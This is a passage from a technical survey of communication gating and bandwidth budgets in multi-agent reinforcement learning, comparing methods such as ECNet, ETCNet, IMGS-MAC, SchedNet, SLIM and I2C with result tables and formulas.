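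The table shows the average score of the four agents that don't know the secret. In brackets is the number of messages sent by the agent that knows it. The other agents sent almost no messages with either ECNet gate.

| Network | Always sending | REINFORCE gate, λ = 0.1 | Gumbel-Softmax gate, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 19.0 (76) | 15.5 (3.4) | 12.3 (2.5) |
| TarMAC | 18.4 (76) | 12.6 (17.4) | 4.6 (1.8) |
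| TarMAC-Sigmoid | 17.9 (76) | 17.1 (6.5) | 12.7 (3.4) |

TarMAC-Sigmoid with a REINFORCE gate is the clear success. The whole team sent about 6.5 messages, compared with 380 when every agent always sends and four for an ideal team. The receivers lost 0.8 points, well within the spread between runs, or 1.9 points compared with CommNet, the best ungated network.

The penalty was necessary for this. With the same network and an unpenalized gate, the informed agent sent about 64 messages. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that IC3Net's unpenalized gate stayed effectively open in its cooperative tasks.

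The Gumbel-Softmax results show partial collapse. One broadcast takes four messages, so CommNet's average of 2.45 means the informed agent broadcast in at most 61% of episodes. If receivers scored 19 in those episodes and 1 in the rest, they would average 12.0, close to their actual average of 12.3. The receivers apparently understood the message when it came, but the informed agent often didn't send it. At 3.6 points per message, sending it would have been well worth the penalty.

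By the same calculation, 1.8 messages could have given receivers in plain TarMAC about 9 points, but these receivers scored 4.6. Misunderstood or late messages must therefore explain more of the loss in plain TarMAC.

### What each technique contributed

Vijay and colleagues removed the two techniques one at a time in Secret, using CommNet and TarMAC-Sigmoid. Alternation raised the receivers' score with both networks and both kinds of gate. Without it, agents using CommNet with Gumbel-Softmax gates stopped sending messages. This is direct evidence that a penalty applied in every episode can stop agents from communicating, even when they would keep communicating if the same penalty applied in only half of the episodes.

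It doesn't show why. Penalizing messages in half the episodes instead of all of them also halves the average penalty, and Vijay and colleagues didn't compare alternation with a constant penalty of λ/2 or with a free period at the start. A designer would need both comparisons to know whether the flag and the free episodes matter.

Alternation likely has an advantage over a free period, because ECNet's agents practice acting without messages in charged episodes from the beginning. In Kalinowska and colleagues' maze, pairs that learned with free messages kept sending them after the penalty rose, possibly because the listener had never practiced acting without them.

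Forwarding had a smaller effect in Secret, though it helped in most cases. In Predator-Prey with Gumbel-Softmax gates and λ = 0.001, TarMAC with forwarding was the best run of all, and TarMAC without it didn't learn the task, but CommNet did better without forwarding.

One possible reason is that CommNet averages its messages, so a receiver can't distinguish a fresh message from a stale one. Canesse and colleagues' system, SLIM, stores all past messages and labels each with its sender and time. Storing messages helped in Predator-Prey except at very low bandwidth. Canesse and colleagues suspect that the messages were then too small to keep positions, times and identities separate.

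### Testing the claim of 75% fewer messages

Vijay and colleagues' best-known claim is that ECNet reduces communication by 75% with no loss of performance. A co-author's project page, *ECNet*, lists this as the key result but does not name the network or gate that produced it.

The figure matches one result from Predator-Prey, where ten predators search a 20×20 grid. The next table shows the share of episodes in which all ten reached the prey, with messages per agent in brackets. An agent that broadcasts to nine teammates on each of 79 useful steps sends 711 messages. Without a communication channel, the team succeeded in 14% of episodes.

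| Network | Always sending | Gumbel-Softmax, λ = 0.001 | Gumbel-Softmax, λ = 0.01 | REINFORCE, λ = 0.005 | REINFORCE, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 79% (711) | 50% (89) | 59% (25) | 30% (60) | 37% (6) |
| TarMAC | 81% (711) | 83% (182) | 21% (7) | 66% (72) | 31% (4) |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid | 66% (711) | 47% (188) | 38% (44) | 50% (32) | 32% (3) |

TarMAC with Gumbel-Softmax gates and λ = 0.001 sent 74% fewer messages and succeeded as often as it did without gates. Its runs had a spread of 5 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But no other gated team succeeded as often as the same network without a gate. At the same λ, CommNet's success rate fell from 79% to 50%. The rate for TarMAC-Sigmoid, the best network in Secret, fell from 66% to 47%.

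Raising TarMAC's penalty tenfold, to 0.01, nearly silenced the team. Each agent sent 7 messages per episode, less than one full broadcast. Success fell to 21%, leaving 7 of the 67 percentage points that communication had added.

TarMAC-Sigmoid's results varied widely between runs. Even with no gate, its success rate averaged 66% with a spread of 36 points. If one run in five always failed and the others succeeded 83% of the time, the average and spread would be about the same. With gates and λ = 0.001, it sent 188 messages on average with a spread of 136. With spreads this large, it is hard to predict from the averages how a single trained team will behave.

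The measure of performance also matters. CommNet with λ = 0.01 looks poor by success rate, at 59% compared with 79%. By that measure, a single straggler turns an otherwise good episode into a failure. But its agents earned 44.0 points on average, compared with 45.3 when they always sent messages and 19.8 for the silent baseline. They kept 95% of the points that communication adds while sending 96% fewer messages. If the reward reflects what the designer wants, this is arguably a better result than the headline one.

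### Teams that would have gained by sending more

CommNet's result also gives a rough value for messages in this task. Those 25 messages per agent added 24.2 points, or nearly 1 point each. A penalty of 0.1 per message, subtracted from the sender's reward, is only about a tenth of that.

The three REINFORCE teams trained at λ = 0.1 sent between 3 and 6 messages per agent. CommNet earned 33.8 points, or 33.2 after penalties. With the messages it learned to send under Gumbel-Softmax, the same network would have earned 41.5 after the same penalty per message. The REINFORCE team therefore fits the definition of collapse, because it would have scored higher by communicating more, even after penalties.

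The lower REINFORCE penalty of 0.005 was too small to justify using the gates that training produced. The table shows each agent's average reward minus that penalty.

| Network | Always sending, after penalties | REINFORCE gate, after penalties |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 41.8 | 27.6 |
| TarMAC | 42.6 | 40.5 |
| TarMAC-Sigmoid | 37.7 | 36.8 |

All three gated teams scored lower on the objective they were trained for than a team that never closes its gates. The difference is small compared with the spread between runs for the two TarMAC networks, but large for CommNet.

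These calculations follow the algorithm in Vijay and colleagues' appendix. Their general formula instead makes the penalty per message ten times as large for a team of ten. With that formula, the gated teams would beat the teams that always send, and CommNet's silence at λ = 0.1 would be reasonable.

### Why one value of λ doesn't fit the next task

Vijay and colleagues had to choose λ separately for each task. Their Gumbel-Softmax penalties ranged from 0.001 in Predator-Prey to 0.1 in a third task, Dynamic Cooperative Navigation. Their REINFORCE penalties ranged from 0.005 to 0.4.

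Raising λ had a milder effect in the navigation task, where shorter episodes are better. Learned gates beat random gates that sent messages equally often. CommNet took 14.8 steps when it always sent messages. With a REINFORCE gate, it took 16.4 steps at λ = 0.2 and sent 29% of possible messages. At λ = 0.4, it took 17.9 steps and sent 16%. Episodes were longer than with constant messaging even at the lower penalty, so the claim of no loss doesn't hold for this task.

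When a trainer adds a penalty to a reward, the result is often this sensitive to the size of the penalty. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives an example with a simulated robot that should earn reward without breaking a safety limit. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but far exceeded the limit, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept to the limit but never learned to earn any reward.

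Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why such jumps happen. A coefficient sets the exchange rate between two goals, and the level that each goal reaches is a by-product. Their smallest example is to choose $x$ between 0 and π/2 to minimise

$$\cos x + c\,\sin x$$

where $\cos x$ is the error on the task and $\sin x$ is the quantity to limit. For any $c$ below 1, the best choice is $x = \pi/2$, which ignores the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is $x = 0$, which uses none of the allowance. No value of $c$ gives anything in between.

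A team with a learned code could behave in the same way. If messages help little until agents exchange enough of them to coordinate, moderate communication may not be the best choice at any penalty. TarMAC's drop from 182 messages to 7 is consistent with this explanation, but also with a smooth decline, because Vijay and colleagues tried only two penalties for each kind of gate in Predator-Prey.

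Finding a useful λ takes many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe a search for a coefficient that removes half of a network's weights, which took seven full runs to come within one percentage point of that target. With five seeds for each value, a similar search for λ would take 35 runs. A sensible grid starts well below the break-even penalty and is spaced by factors of two or three, since a tenfold step can skip the useful range.

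### One policy for many penalties

Vijay and colleagues suggested that future work might train a single model for several penalty levels, so that users could change the penalty without retraining. ECNet already does part of this, because its flag distinguishes a penalty of zero from a penalty of λ. The natural extension is to replace the flag with the value of λ and draw a new value for each episode. Keeping zero among the possible values would still let agents practice communicating without a penalty.

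Most researchers still train a separate team for each setting. Canesse and colleagues tested seven bandwidth limits with four seeds each, and their full comparison took about 600 training runs. Three other papers from autumn 2026 come closer to a single adjustable policy, but none tests ECNet's extension directly.

The closest match is *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026). In one task, two agents must each reach a landmark that only their partner can identify. Messages have ten parts, each with its own gate, and sending a part uses 0.2 units of energy. Most of the methods compared train 21 separate teams, one for each weighting of task reward against energy, but MO-MIX trains a single network that takes the weighting as an input.

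Xia and Herrmann score each method by the area of good trade-offs its policies cover. MO-MIX scored 2,016, while the three best methods with separate teams scored 2,567 to 2,587, even though MO-MIX's one network got the whole training budget and the other methods had to split theirs 21 ways. But MO-MIX was also limited to a short list of moves and messages, while the others used continuous values, so the gap may have little to do with sharing one network. Moving also uses energy, so the scores don't isolate the effect of message penalties.

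*Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the bandwidth instead of the message penalty. In each training episode, only the first part of every message got through, and the fraction was chosen at random. The trained policy averaged −0.2 points when a quarter of each message arrived and −0.4 when all of it did. One policy can therefore cope with very different bandwidths, but these agents broadcast at every step and never had to decide whether to send. There is also no baseline without communication, so the messages may not have mattered much.

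The idea is furthest developed for single language-model agents. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents with many different budgets for tokens, tool calls or steps in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. At each turn, the prompt states the total budget and how much is left. The agents learned to adjust their use to the stated budget, even for budgets they hadn't seen in training. A gate could use the same information, since an agent with two broadcasts left should be more selective than one with twenty. But a language model can already use its tools when this training starts, so the results don't show whether agents could learn a new protocol under such varied budgets.

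## Learning to talk first, then cutting messages to a budget

ECNet mixes free and charged episodes from the start of training. Several other systems train in two stages. They keep every gate open until the team can do the task, then limit the messages, usually to a budget $b$. By then the agents have a protocol, so dropping a useful message lowers the reward, and the agents can learn from the difference.

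In the small model of a closing gate, a team that enters the second stage with comprehension $q$ = 0.9 is already past the break-even point for any penalty below 0.9Δ, so the gate doesn't initially move towards silence. But learning to talk first can make messages hard to cut later. In Kalinowska and colleagues' maze, pairs that had learned without a message penalty kept sending most of their messages after the penalty rose. A two-stage method therefore needs a more forceful way of cutting messages than a slowly rising penalty.

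### Training the gate last

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, tried several ways of training a 0-or-1 gate directly, including approximate gradients, without success. Their system, Gated-ACML, first trains everything except the gate. It then treats the gate as a classification problem. For each observation, a trained critic, which is a network that predicts future reward, compares two outcomes:

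$$\Delta Q_i = Q(a_i^C, a_{-i}^C) - Q(a_i^I, a_{-i}^C)$$

Here $a_i^C$ is the action that agent $i$ chooses with communication, $a_i^I$ is the action it chooses without, and $a_{-i}^C$ is its teammates' actions. The gate learns to predict whether $\Delta Q_i$ is above a threshold $T$. To remove 80% of messages, the trainer sorts recent values of $\Delta Q_i$ and sets $T$ at the 80th percentile. The designer chooses what share of messages to remove and doesn't have to set a penalty for each message.

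This comparison leaves out whatever agent $i$'s message does for its teammates, because their actions are the same in both terms of $\Delta Q_i$. In Secret, the informed agent takes the rewarded action with or without communication, so its $\Delta Q_i$ is zero and the gate would learn to withhold the only message that matters. Anyone who adapts the method to such a task should compare the receivers' actions with and without the message.

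*Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by training the gate on reward. Its method, ETCNet, first trains the message encoder and the action network with constant communication, then freezes both. It then uses reinforcement learning to train the gate to earn as much reward as possible within a limit on messages.

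Hu and colleagues calculate that limit from the channel itself. Suppose that $N$ agents take $F$ steps per second, and that each sends a message of $L$ symbols to each of its $N-1$ teammates on a share $b$ of steps. A channel that carries $n$ symbols per second then allows

$$b = \frac{n}{N(N-1)LF}$$

For example, four agents that each send a separate ten-symbol message to every teammate, ten times per second, produce 1,200 symbols per second. A channel that carries 300 symbols per second limits them to a budget of 25%. But if one radio broadcast reaches all three teammates at once, the factor $N-1$ drops out and the same channel allows 75%. It's worth checking which case applies before training, because a budget three times too tight may reduce reward unnecessarily.

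### A pull towards a chosen rate

Karten and colleagues built a curriculum called the Enforcers for the agents that later worked with people in Traffic Junction. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} - \lambda R_{\text{comm}}$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the task reward. The second term changes over three phases, and the team has to reach a set level of success before it moves on:

1. The gate stays open and $R_{\text{comm}} = 0$.
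2. The agents control the gate, and $R_{\text{comm}} = |1-c|$, where $c$ is the share of possible messages they send. They lose reward by withholding messages, so the gate stays mostly open while they get used to controlling it.
3. $R_{\text{comm}}$ becomes a penalty for being away from the budget $b$.

The third phase borrows from the controllers that engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed steady. Its main term, as printed, is

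$$R_P = \begin{cases} \dfrac{b-c}{b} & c \le b \\[2mm] \dfrac{b-c}{1-b} & c > b \end{cases}$$

The second line appears to have the wrong sign. It is negative when the team exceeds its budget, and the trainer subtracts it, so the team would get a bonus for exceeding the budget, and the largest bonus for sending all the time. Karten and colleagues describe the term as a penalty proportional to the distance from the budget, and their trained teams did end up near their budgets, so they evidently meant $(c-b)/(1-b)$.

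With that correction, the penalty is 0 at the budget and rises to 1 for both silence and constant sending, which makes it a strong safeguard against collapse. When the budget is low, the penalty rises much faster below it than above it. At $b$ = 10%, falling one percentage point below the budget adds nine times as much penalty as going one point above it. However, a team with a 30% budget has no reason to send less, even if it needs only 10% of its messages.

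Karten and colleagues add two smaller terms:

$$R_D^i = R_P^i - R_P^{i-1}, \qquad R_I^i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} R_P^j$$

$R_D$ reacts to sudden changes, such as a burst of messages, and $R_I$ builds up when the team stays away from its budget. The weights are 1 for $R_P$, 1 for $R_D$ and 0.02 for $R_I$. The size of $R_I$ is capped at 50, so it adds at most 1 after weighting. If $R_P$ is a distance, and so never negative, the sum $R_I$ can only grow. Once it reaches the cap, it stays constant and no longer affects what the agents learn.

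The table shows how closely teams kept to their budgets in Traffic Junction, and how often they avoided collisions.

| Budget | Easy: messages sent | Easy: success | Medium: messages sent | Medium: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 99.3% | 100% | 95.9% |
| 90% | 89% | 98.3% | 88% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 78% | 98.6% | 68% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 59% | 98.0% | 45% | 94.7% |
| 30% | 28% | 98.3% | 26% | 93.1% |
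| 20% | 20% | 95.9% | not reported | not reported |

These teams clearly use their channel. Singh and colleagues' silent teams avoided collisions in only 30% of episodes at the easy junction and 3% at the medium one. Karten and colleagues found that cars tend to announce themselves when they enter and later send messages only at key points, which is how they manage with so few.

The losses look larger when counted as failures. At the easy junction, the failure rate rises from 0.7% to 1.7% when the team sends 28% of its messages, and to 4.1% when it sends 20%. At the medium junction, it rises from 4.1% to 6.9%. With three seeds per setting, the smaller differences may be chance. The budget is only a target, and two teams at the easy junction exceeded theirs by 8 or 9 percentage points, so a channel with a fixed capacity would need a budget set below that capacity.

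The curriculum needed much less training than an ordinary gate. The next table compares teams that all send messages from a fixed set of learned vectors. The Enforcers use the lowest budget that Karten and colleagues judged to preserve performance.

| | Always sending | Ordinary learned gate | Enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy junction, training epochs | 199 | 1,262 | 199 + 35 |
| Easy junction, success | 99.3% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
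| Medium junction, training epochs | 927 | 1,518 | 927 + 196 |
| Medium junction, success | 95.9% | 92.0% | 94.7% |
| Predator-Prey 5×5, reward | 2.18 | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| Predator-Prey 10×10, reward | 7.13 | 5.69 | 7.22 |

But the Enforcers are hard to tune. Karten and colleagues write that "only carefully determined ranges work" for the hyperparameters, and that outside these ranges the team doesn't settle at its budget. The method therefore replaces one sensitive number, the message penalty, with several. If the trainer saves the team before the last phase, retrying after a failure takes about 35 epochs on the easy junction instead of 234.

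When a person drives one of the cars, the best budget may differ from the one that is best for agents alone. Karten and colleagues had 126 participants drive with teams trained at budgets of 100%, 50% and 30%, using an interface that showed the agents' messages as warning triangles on a map. Participants avoided a collision in 74.6% of trials at the 100% budget, 80.1% at 50% and 79.1% at 30%. Their decisions took 1.12, 0.98 and 1.16 seconds, in the same order. Karten and colleagues suggest that people find very rare messages hard to recall. The success rates at 50% and 30% are too close to separate, but the faster decisions favor 50%.

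### Removing messages that change nothing

In IMGS-MAC, the system from their paper on lossless sparse communication, Karten and colleagues cut messages without retraining the team. They looked for null messages, whose removal leaves the reward unchanged, and blocked them.

This works best if each message has a clear meaning, so the first stage adds an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a compressed version. Each agent's decoder receives the agent's own hidden state together with the incoming messages, and tries to reconstruct what every agent in the team observes. The training loss includes

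$$L_1 = \lambda_1\, U(s_t, \hat{s}_t^{\,i})$$

where $s_t$ is the combined observations of all agents, $\hat{s}_t^{\,i}$ is agent $i$'s reconstruction, and $U$ measures the error. The message encoder therefore gets a useful training signal even before any receiver knows how to act on messages, which is when the task reward offers least guidance.

In the second stage, the trainer runs the finished team and checks, for each message in its vocabulary, whether sending it changes the reward by more than about 0.001. Any message that doesn't change the reward by that much goes into a table, and the agents stop sending it. The communication rate that remains is the team's lossless budget $b^*$. The next table gives averages over ten seeds for this method and for I2C, an earlier method that uses a learned value function to predict the effect of each message.

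| Task | Type of message | $b^*$, IMGS-MAC | $b^*$, I2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction, easy | Continuous | 0.61 | not reported |
| Traffic Junction, hard | Continuous | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Traffic Junction, easy | Discrete | 0.82 | not reported |
| Traffic Junction, medium | Discrete | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Predator-Prey, hard | Continuous | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Predator-Prey, hard | Discrete | 0.26 | 0.48 |

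These budgets depend on the particular team as much as on the task. At the hard junction, $b^*$ had a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs, so one team might need a fifth of its messages and another most of them. A designer should measure $b^*$ for the team that will be deployed.

They also overstate how many messages a task requires. At the easy junction, teams with discrete messages needed 82% of them after blocking, but the Enforcers' teams, which also used discrete messages, succeeded in 98.3% of episodes with 28%. A lookup table can only block a given message always or never, so it can't keep the first announcement and drop the repeats.

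Suppose that in Secret all agents broadcast at every useful step, and the informed agent always sends the same message for a given secret. The test would block the other agents' messages as null. But it would allow all 76 of the informed agent's messages, or 20% of the total, although an ideal team needs only the four messages of a single broadcast. A trained gate could learn to stop after that broadcast, because it can take into account what the agent has already sent.

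The autoencoder made messages more informative. At the easy junction with continuous messages, 53% of the messages from always-sending IC3Net teams were null, compared with 6% for IMGS-MAC. At the medium junction with discrete messages, the shares were 96% and 20%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table, though, because blocking 6% of messages would leave 94%, not 61%. One possible reason is that blocking some messages makes others removable, a limitation Karten and colleagues acknowledge.

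If the channel allows less than $b^*$, the team has to give up useful messages, and some retraining is necessary. IMGS-MAC then adds a second term to the loss:

$$L_2 = \lambda_2 \big\| m_{\text{AVG}}^i - \big(b + (1 - b^*)\big) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $m_{\text{AVG}}^i$ is the share of steps on which agent $i$ sends. The target is higher than $b$, apparently because it includes the share $1-b^*$ of messages that the table blocks. At $b = b^*$ the target is 1, so the gate stays open and only the table blocks messages.

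This fine-tuning took less than 10% of the total training epochs, and the team kept to its new budget after a few dozen epochs. Training in two stages took about half as many epochs as learning to act, communicate and respect a budget all at once. The comparison used a mild budget of 70%, which the average team could have met in five of the table's six settings just by blocking null messages. Still, a designer can fine-tune the same pretrained team for several budgets, so the two-stage method saves more training when there are more budgets to try.

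### Can a single objective find the lossless solution?

Karten and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for cutting messages last. Lossless communication requires first finding the highest reward that any policy can reach, then finding the policy that reaches it with the fewest messages. The usual objective, task reward minus λ per message, combines these two problems, and for some values of λ its best policy earns less task reward than is possible.

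Suppose a team has ten messages worth 1 point each, ten worth 0.05 points each, and many worth nothing. The lossless solution sends only the twenty messages that have value. At λ = 0.1, the best policy sends only the ten 1-point messages and loses half a point. At λ = 0.04, it sends all twenty, so maximizing the single objective can give the lossless solution. In a task with a limited number of steps and choices, some positive λ is always small enough to do this.

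In practice, the designer doesn't know how small λ has to be, and a smaller λ also weakens the pressure to drop useless messages. With a noisy method such as REINFORCE, random variation in the task reward may outweigh that pressure. Secret is an easy case because every penalty up to 3.6 leads to the same ideal policy. In a task with many slightly useful messages, the range of usable penalties may be very narrow.

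The argument applies only when λ is a tool for reducing traffic. If λ represents the use of a real resource such as energy, lossless communication isn't the right goal.

### Penalties that switch off below the budget

A penalty can also apply only when the team exceeds its budget. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, tested two versions of this idea. The first adds to the loss

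$$\lambda_c \max(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - B)^2$$

where $C$ is the number of bits that the team sends per step, $B$ is the limit and $\lambda_c$ = 0.01. Below the limit the penalty is zero, so it can't push a team that is already quiet any closer to silence.

Just above the limit the penalty is tiny, so a team tends to settle slightly over its budget. If one more bit per step is worth $v$, the team stops cutting when the penalty's slope equals that value:

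$$2\lambda_c(C - B) = v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C - B = \frac{v}{2\lambda_c}$$

The more valuable the messages are, the further the team overshoots. Farooq and Iqbal measured an average violation of 8%.

Their second version uses the self-adjusting price described earlier:

$$\lambda^{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda^k + \alpha(\mathbb{E}[C] - B)\big)$$

Here $k$ counts updates and α = 0.001. The penalty weight keeps rising as long as the team is over its budget. It settled after 200 to 300 episodes. The average budget violation fell to under 2%, but this version needed more careful tuning.

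Farooq and Iqbal tested both in a search-and-rescue task on a 20×20 grid, where four agents with 5×5 views look for three to five targets among moving obstacles. A message is one of 16 learned symbols and takes 4 bits. The results are averages over eight seeds.

| Team | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 13.8% | 0 |
| Always sending | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Sending at random | 22.1% | 1,400 |
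| Sending on a fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Learned gate, penalty above the limit | 38.8% | 800 |
| Learned gate, adjusted price | 37.9% | 785 |

The two learned gates beat the fixed schedule by more than 11 percentage points while using slightly fewer bits, so the choice of when to send mattered. They also slightly outperformed the team that always sends. Part of that gap comes from their larger networks, since an always-sending team with the same number of parameters reached 36.1%.

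Besides the penalty for exceeding the budget, the full system subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every message and adds a small penalty on open gates to the loss. Both still apply below the budget, so these results don't show that a penalty for exceeding it is enough by itself. The next table shows what happened when Farooq and Iqbal removed these two penalties.

| Ordinary message penalties | Success | Bits per episode |
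|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| In the reward only | 37.1% | 1,245 |
| In the loss only | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

Without the ordinary penalties, the team sent about 720 messages per episode, compared with 200 for the full system. If the penalty above the limit was still active in that run, it had very little effect. Farooq and Iqbal train the gate together with the rest of the network, so here again a fixed penalty reduced traffic without silencing the team. But when they raised the gate's threshold for sending until the team used only 200 bits, success fell to 18.9%, close to the silent baseline. They tested only this one simulated task.

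An adjusted per-message penalty offers some protection against collapse, since it falls to zero when a team stops sending messages. But removing the penalty doesn't reopen the gate if the agents have forgotten their protocol, because sending then brings no reward. The Enforcers goes further by also penalizing a team for sending too little. Removing the max from the formula for the per-message penalty would have a similar effect, because the penalty could then become negative, which would reward sending.

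Adjusted penalties can also reduce reward. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) note that earlier algorithms of this type, which limited unsafe behavior by single agents, did well on safety but earned poor rewards. Their multi-agent version kept to its safety limits with comparable reward, so low reward isn't inevitable. A designer who uses an adjusted penalty for messages should still compare the team's reward with that of an unrestricted team, because a team that has stopped communicating also stays within the budget.

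### Limits built into the channel

The channel itself can enforce a budget. *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019) introduces SchedNet, in which only $k$ of the $n$ agents may broadcast at each step. Each agent calculates a weight from its own observation, and the $k$ agents with the highest weights broadcast. Real radios can do this without a central controller, with a variant of the rules that Wi-Fi devices use to take turns.

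Kim and colleagues tested SchedNet with four predators chasing a moving prey, only one of which could broadcast at each step. One predator had a 5×5 view and the others 3×3. In a sample of 25 steps, the predator with the wider view broadcast 14 times and the others 3 or 4 times each. The team performed 43% better than one that took turns in a fixed order. In a second task, where each of two agents could see only the other's situation, the improvement was 32%.

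A team with such a cap can't go silent, because exactly $k$ agents broadcast at every step, though their messages may still be meaningless. The method has no penalty to tune, and the team can't exceed its budget. But the team also can't save messages when nobody has anything to report, or send more when several agents have urgent news. In Secret with $k$ = 1, the team would send 76 messages in the 19 useful steps, although it needs only four. A hard cap therefore suits teams limited by a shared radio channel better than teams limited by battery power.

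Another option is to let every agent send at every step but make the messages smaller. In CommNet and IC3Net, the message is the hidden state that the agent also uses to choose its own actions, so shrinking it damages the agent's ability to act. Cutting the message from 64 numbers to 4 would leave the agent with only four numbers for choosing actions. A drop in performance could then come from the smaller network as well as from the lost information.

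SLIM, from Canesse and colleagues, separates the two. Each agent encodes its observation once. The full encoding goes straight to its own action network, while a second encoder compresses a copy into a short message. Canesse and colleagues define a bandwidth limit β for each agent and step:

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta$$

Here σ is the share of the team that receives the message, $k$ is now the number of rounds of messages per step, and $d$ is the number of values in each message. At β = 64, SLIM matched or beat the other methods. At the medium junction, for instance, it avoided collisions in 97% of episodes, compared with 81% for IC3Net and 77% for CommNet. As β fell towards 1, CommNet, IC3Net and the attention-based CommFormer performed much worse in most tasks. SLIM's performance fell only a little, most clearly in Traffic Junction.

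Since nothing in SLIM can close the channel, a penalty can't silence the agents. Whether small messages save anything depends on the hardware. Canesse and colleagues point out that β leaves out packet headers, delays and competition for the channel. If every transmission needs a long header, cutting a message from 64 values to one saves much less than the change in β would indicate, and sending less often is the better option. Separating the message encoder from the network that the agent uses for its own decisions would help a gated team too, because the trainer could change the encoder without disturbing that network.

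### Can messages adapt to the final gate?

The main objection to training in two stages is that the agents develop their messages while messages are unlimited. A sender that reports at every step only needs to describe what it sees now, because the next report follows immediately. If it can send only one message every ten steps, it should also summarise what it has seen since the last one, or say where it is heading. Receivers have to change too, because they must act on older information.

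This can't happen in ETCNet, because the encoder sees only the current observation, and Hu and colleagues freeze it together with the action network before they train the gate. Even a perfect gate can only choose among messages designed for constant communication. The same applies when IMGS-MAC blocks null messages, though it removes only messages that the team can do without.

Kim and colleagues trained SchedNet's parts together for this reason. When the schedule changes, different messages arrive, so the receivers have to adapt, which in turn changes what the senders should encode and who should get the channel. Their results give the objection some support. They took another communication system, trained it without a limit, and then let its agents broadcast one at a time in a fixed order. It needed more steps than SchedNet to catch the prey, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its agents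 relying on outdated messages. But the two systems also differed in design and in how they chose the sender, so the lack of training under the limit may explain only part of the gap.

One way to address this problem is to keep training everything in the second stage. When IMGS-MAC fine-tunes a team for a budget below $b^*$, it trains the gate along with the rest of the network, so both messages and actions can adjust. The Enforcers also keep training the action network while they tighten the budget. At the medium junction, the Enforcers' team performed within about a percentage point of a team that always sends, which suggests that any mismatch between its messages and its gate did little harm.

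Fine-tuning may still be too short for agents to develop a different code. The lock-in in the maze shows that a working protocol can survive long after a better one becomes available. Karten and colleagues don't compare fine-tuning the whole network with training only the gate. A designer could do this with little extra compute by starting both from the same saved team and giving them the same budget. If full fine-tuning earns clearly more reward, the old messages suited the new gate poorly. If the two score the same, either the messages already suited it or the agents are locked in. Distinguishing these explanations would require training a team under the budget for much longer.

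Dropping some messages at random during the first stage is a simple precaution. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing randomly chosen messages with zeros made training more robust to redundant messages and communication errors, and they saw similar effects in their own experiments. Random drops would also give receivers practice at acting without messages. The share of dropped messages should be low at first, because an untrained team needs most of its messages to learn what they mean.

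## Sending only when a measured trigger says a message is needed

An agent can also use a measurement to decide when to communicate. At each step it calculates, for example, how far its beliefs differ from a teammate's, and it sends a message only if the result exceeds a threshold. Gated-ACML was an early example, which tested how much communication improves an agent's own action. These methods don't penalize messages, so they remove the pressure that silences penalized agents. However, the designer has to choose a threshold, and the measurement has to reflect how useful a message is.

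### Asking the teammates who matter

*Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) introduced I2C, in which agents ask for information instead of broadcasting it. An agent can send a short request to a teammate it sees, and the teammate replies with its encoded observation. The agent uses a small network to choose whom to ask, based on its own observation and the teammate's identity.

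This network learns from labels rather than from reward. During training, a critic estimates the team's future reward from every agent's observations and actions. Ding and colleagues convert these estimates into two sets of probabilities for agent $i$'s next action. One set, $P$, takes teammate $j$'s action into account, and the other, $P'$, leaves it out. If the two differ by at least δ, the label is 1, meaning "ask $j$".

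The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_k P(k)\,\ln\frac{P(k)}{P'(k)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a car is equally likely to brake or drive on if it ignores the car ahead, but brakes with probability 0.9 if it takes that car's action into account. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37$$

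The car should ask if δ = 0.3 but not if δ = 0.4. The order of the two distributions matters, because swapping them gives 0.51.

In their experiments, Ding and colleagues first trained the asking network on data from a team that another algorithm had already trained. They then kept that network fixed while the agents learned to act and to use messages. Useless early messages therefore can't close the gate, whereas they can when a penalty applies from the first episode.

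I2C was tested on a task in which seven agents try to occupy seven landmarks without colliding. The table compares it with MADDPG, the algorithm it extends, and with two versions of I2C in which agents request messages differently.

| Whom agents ask | Landmarks occupied | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (MADDPG) | 4.25 | −1.26 |
| Visible teammates at random, about as often as I2C | 4.79 | −1.30 |
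| All visible teammates | 4.69 | −1.08 |
| Teammates chosen by I2C | 6.13 | −0.73 |

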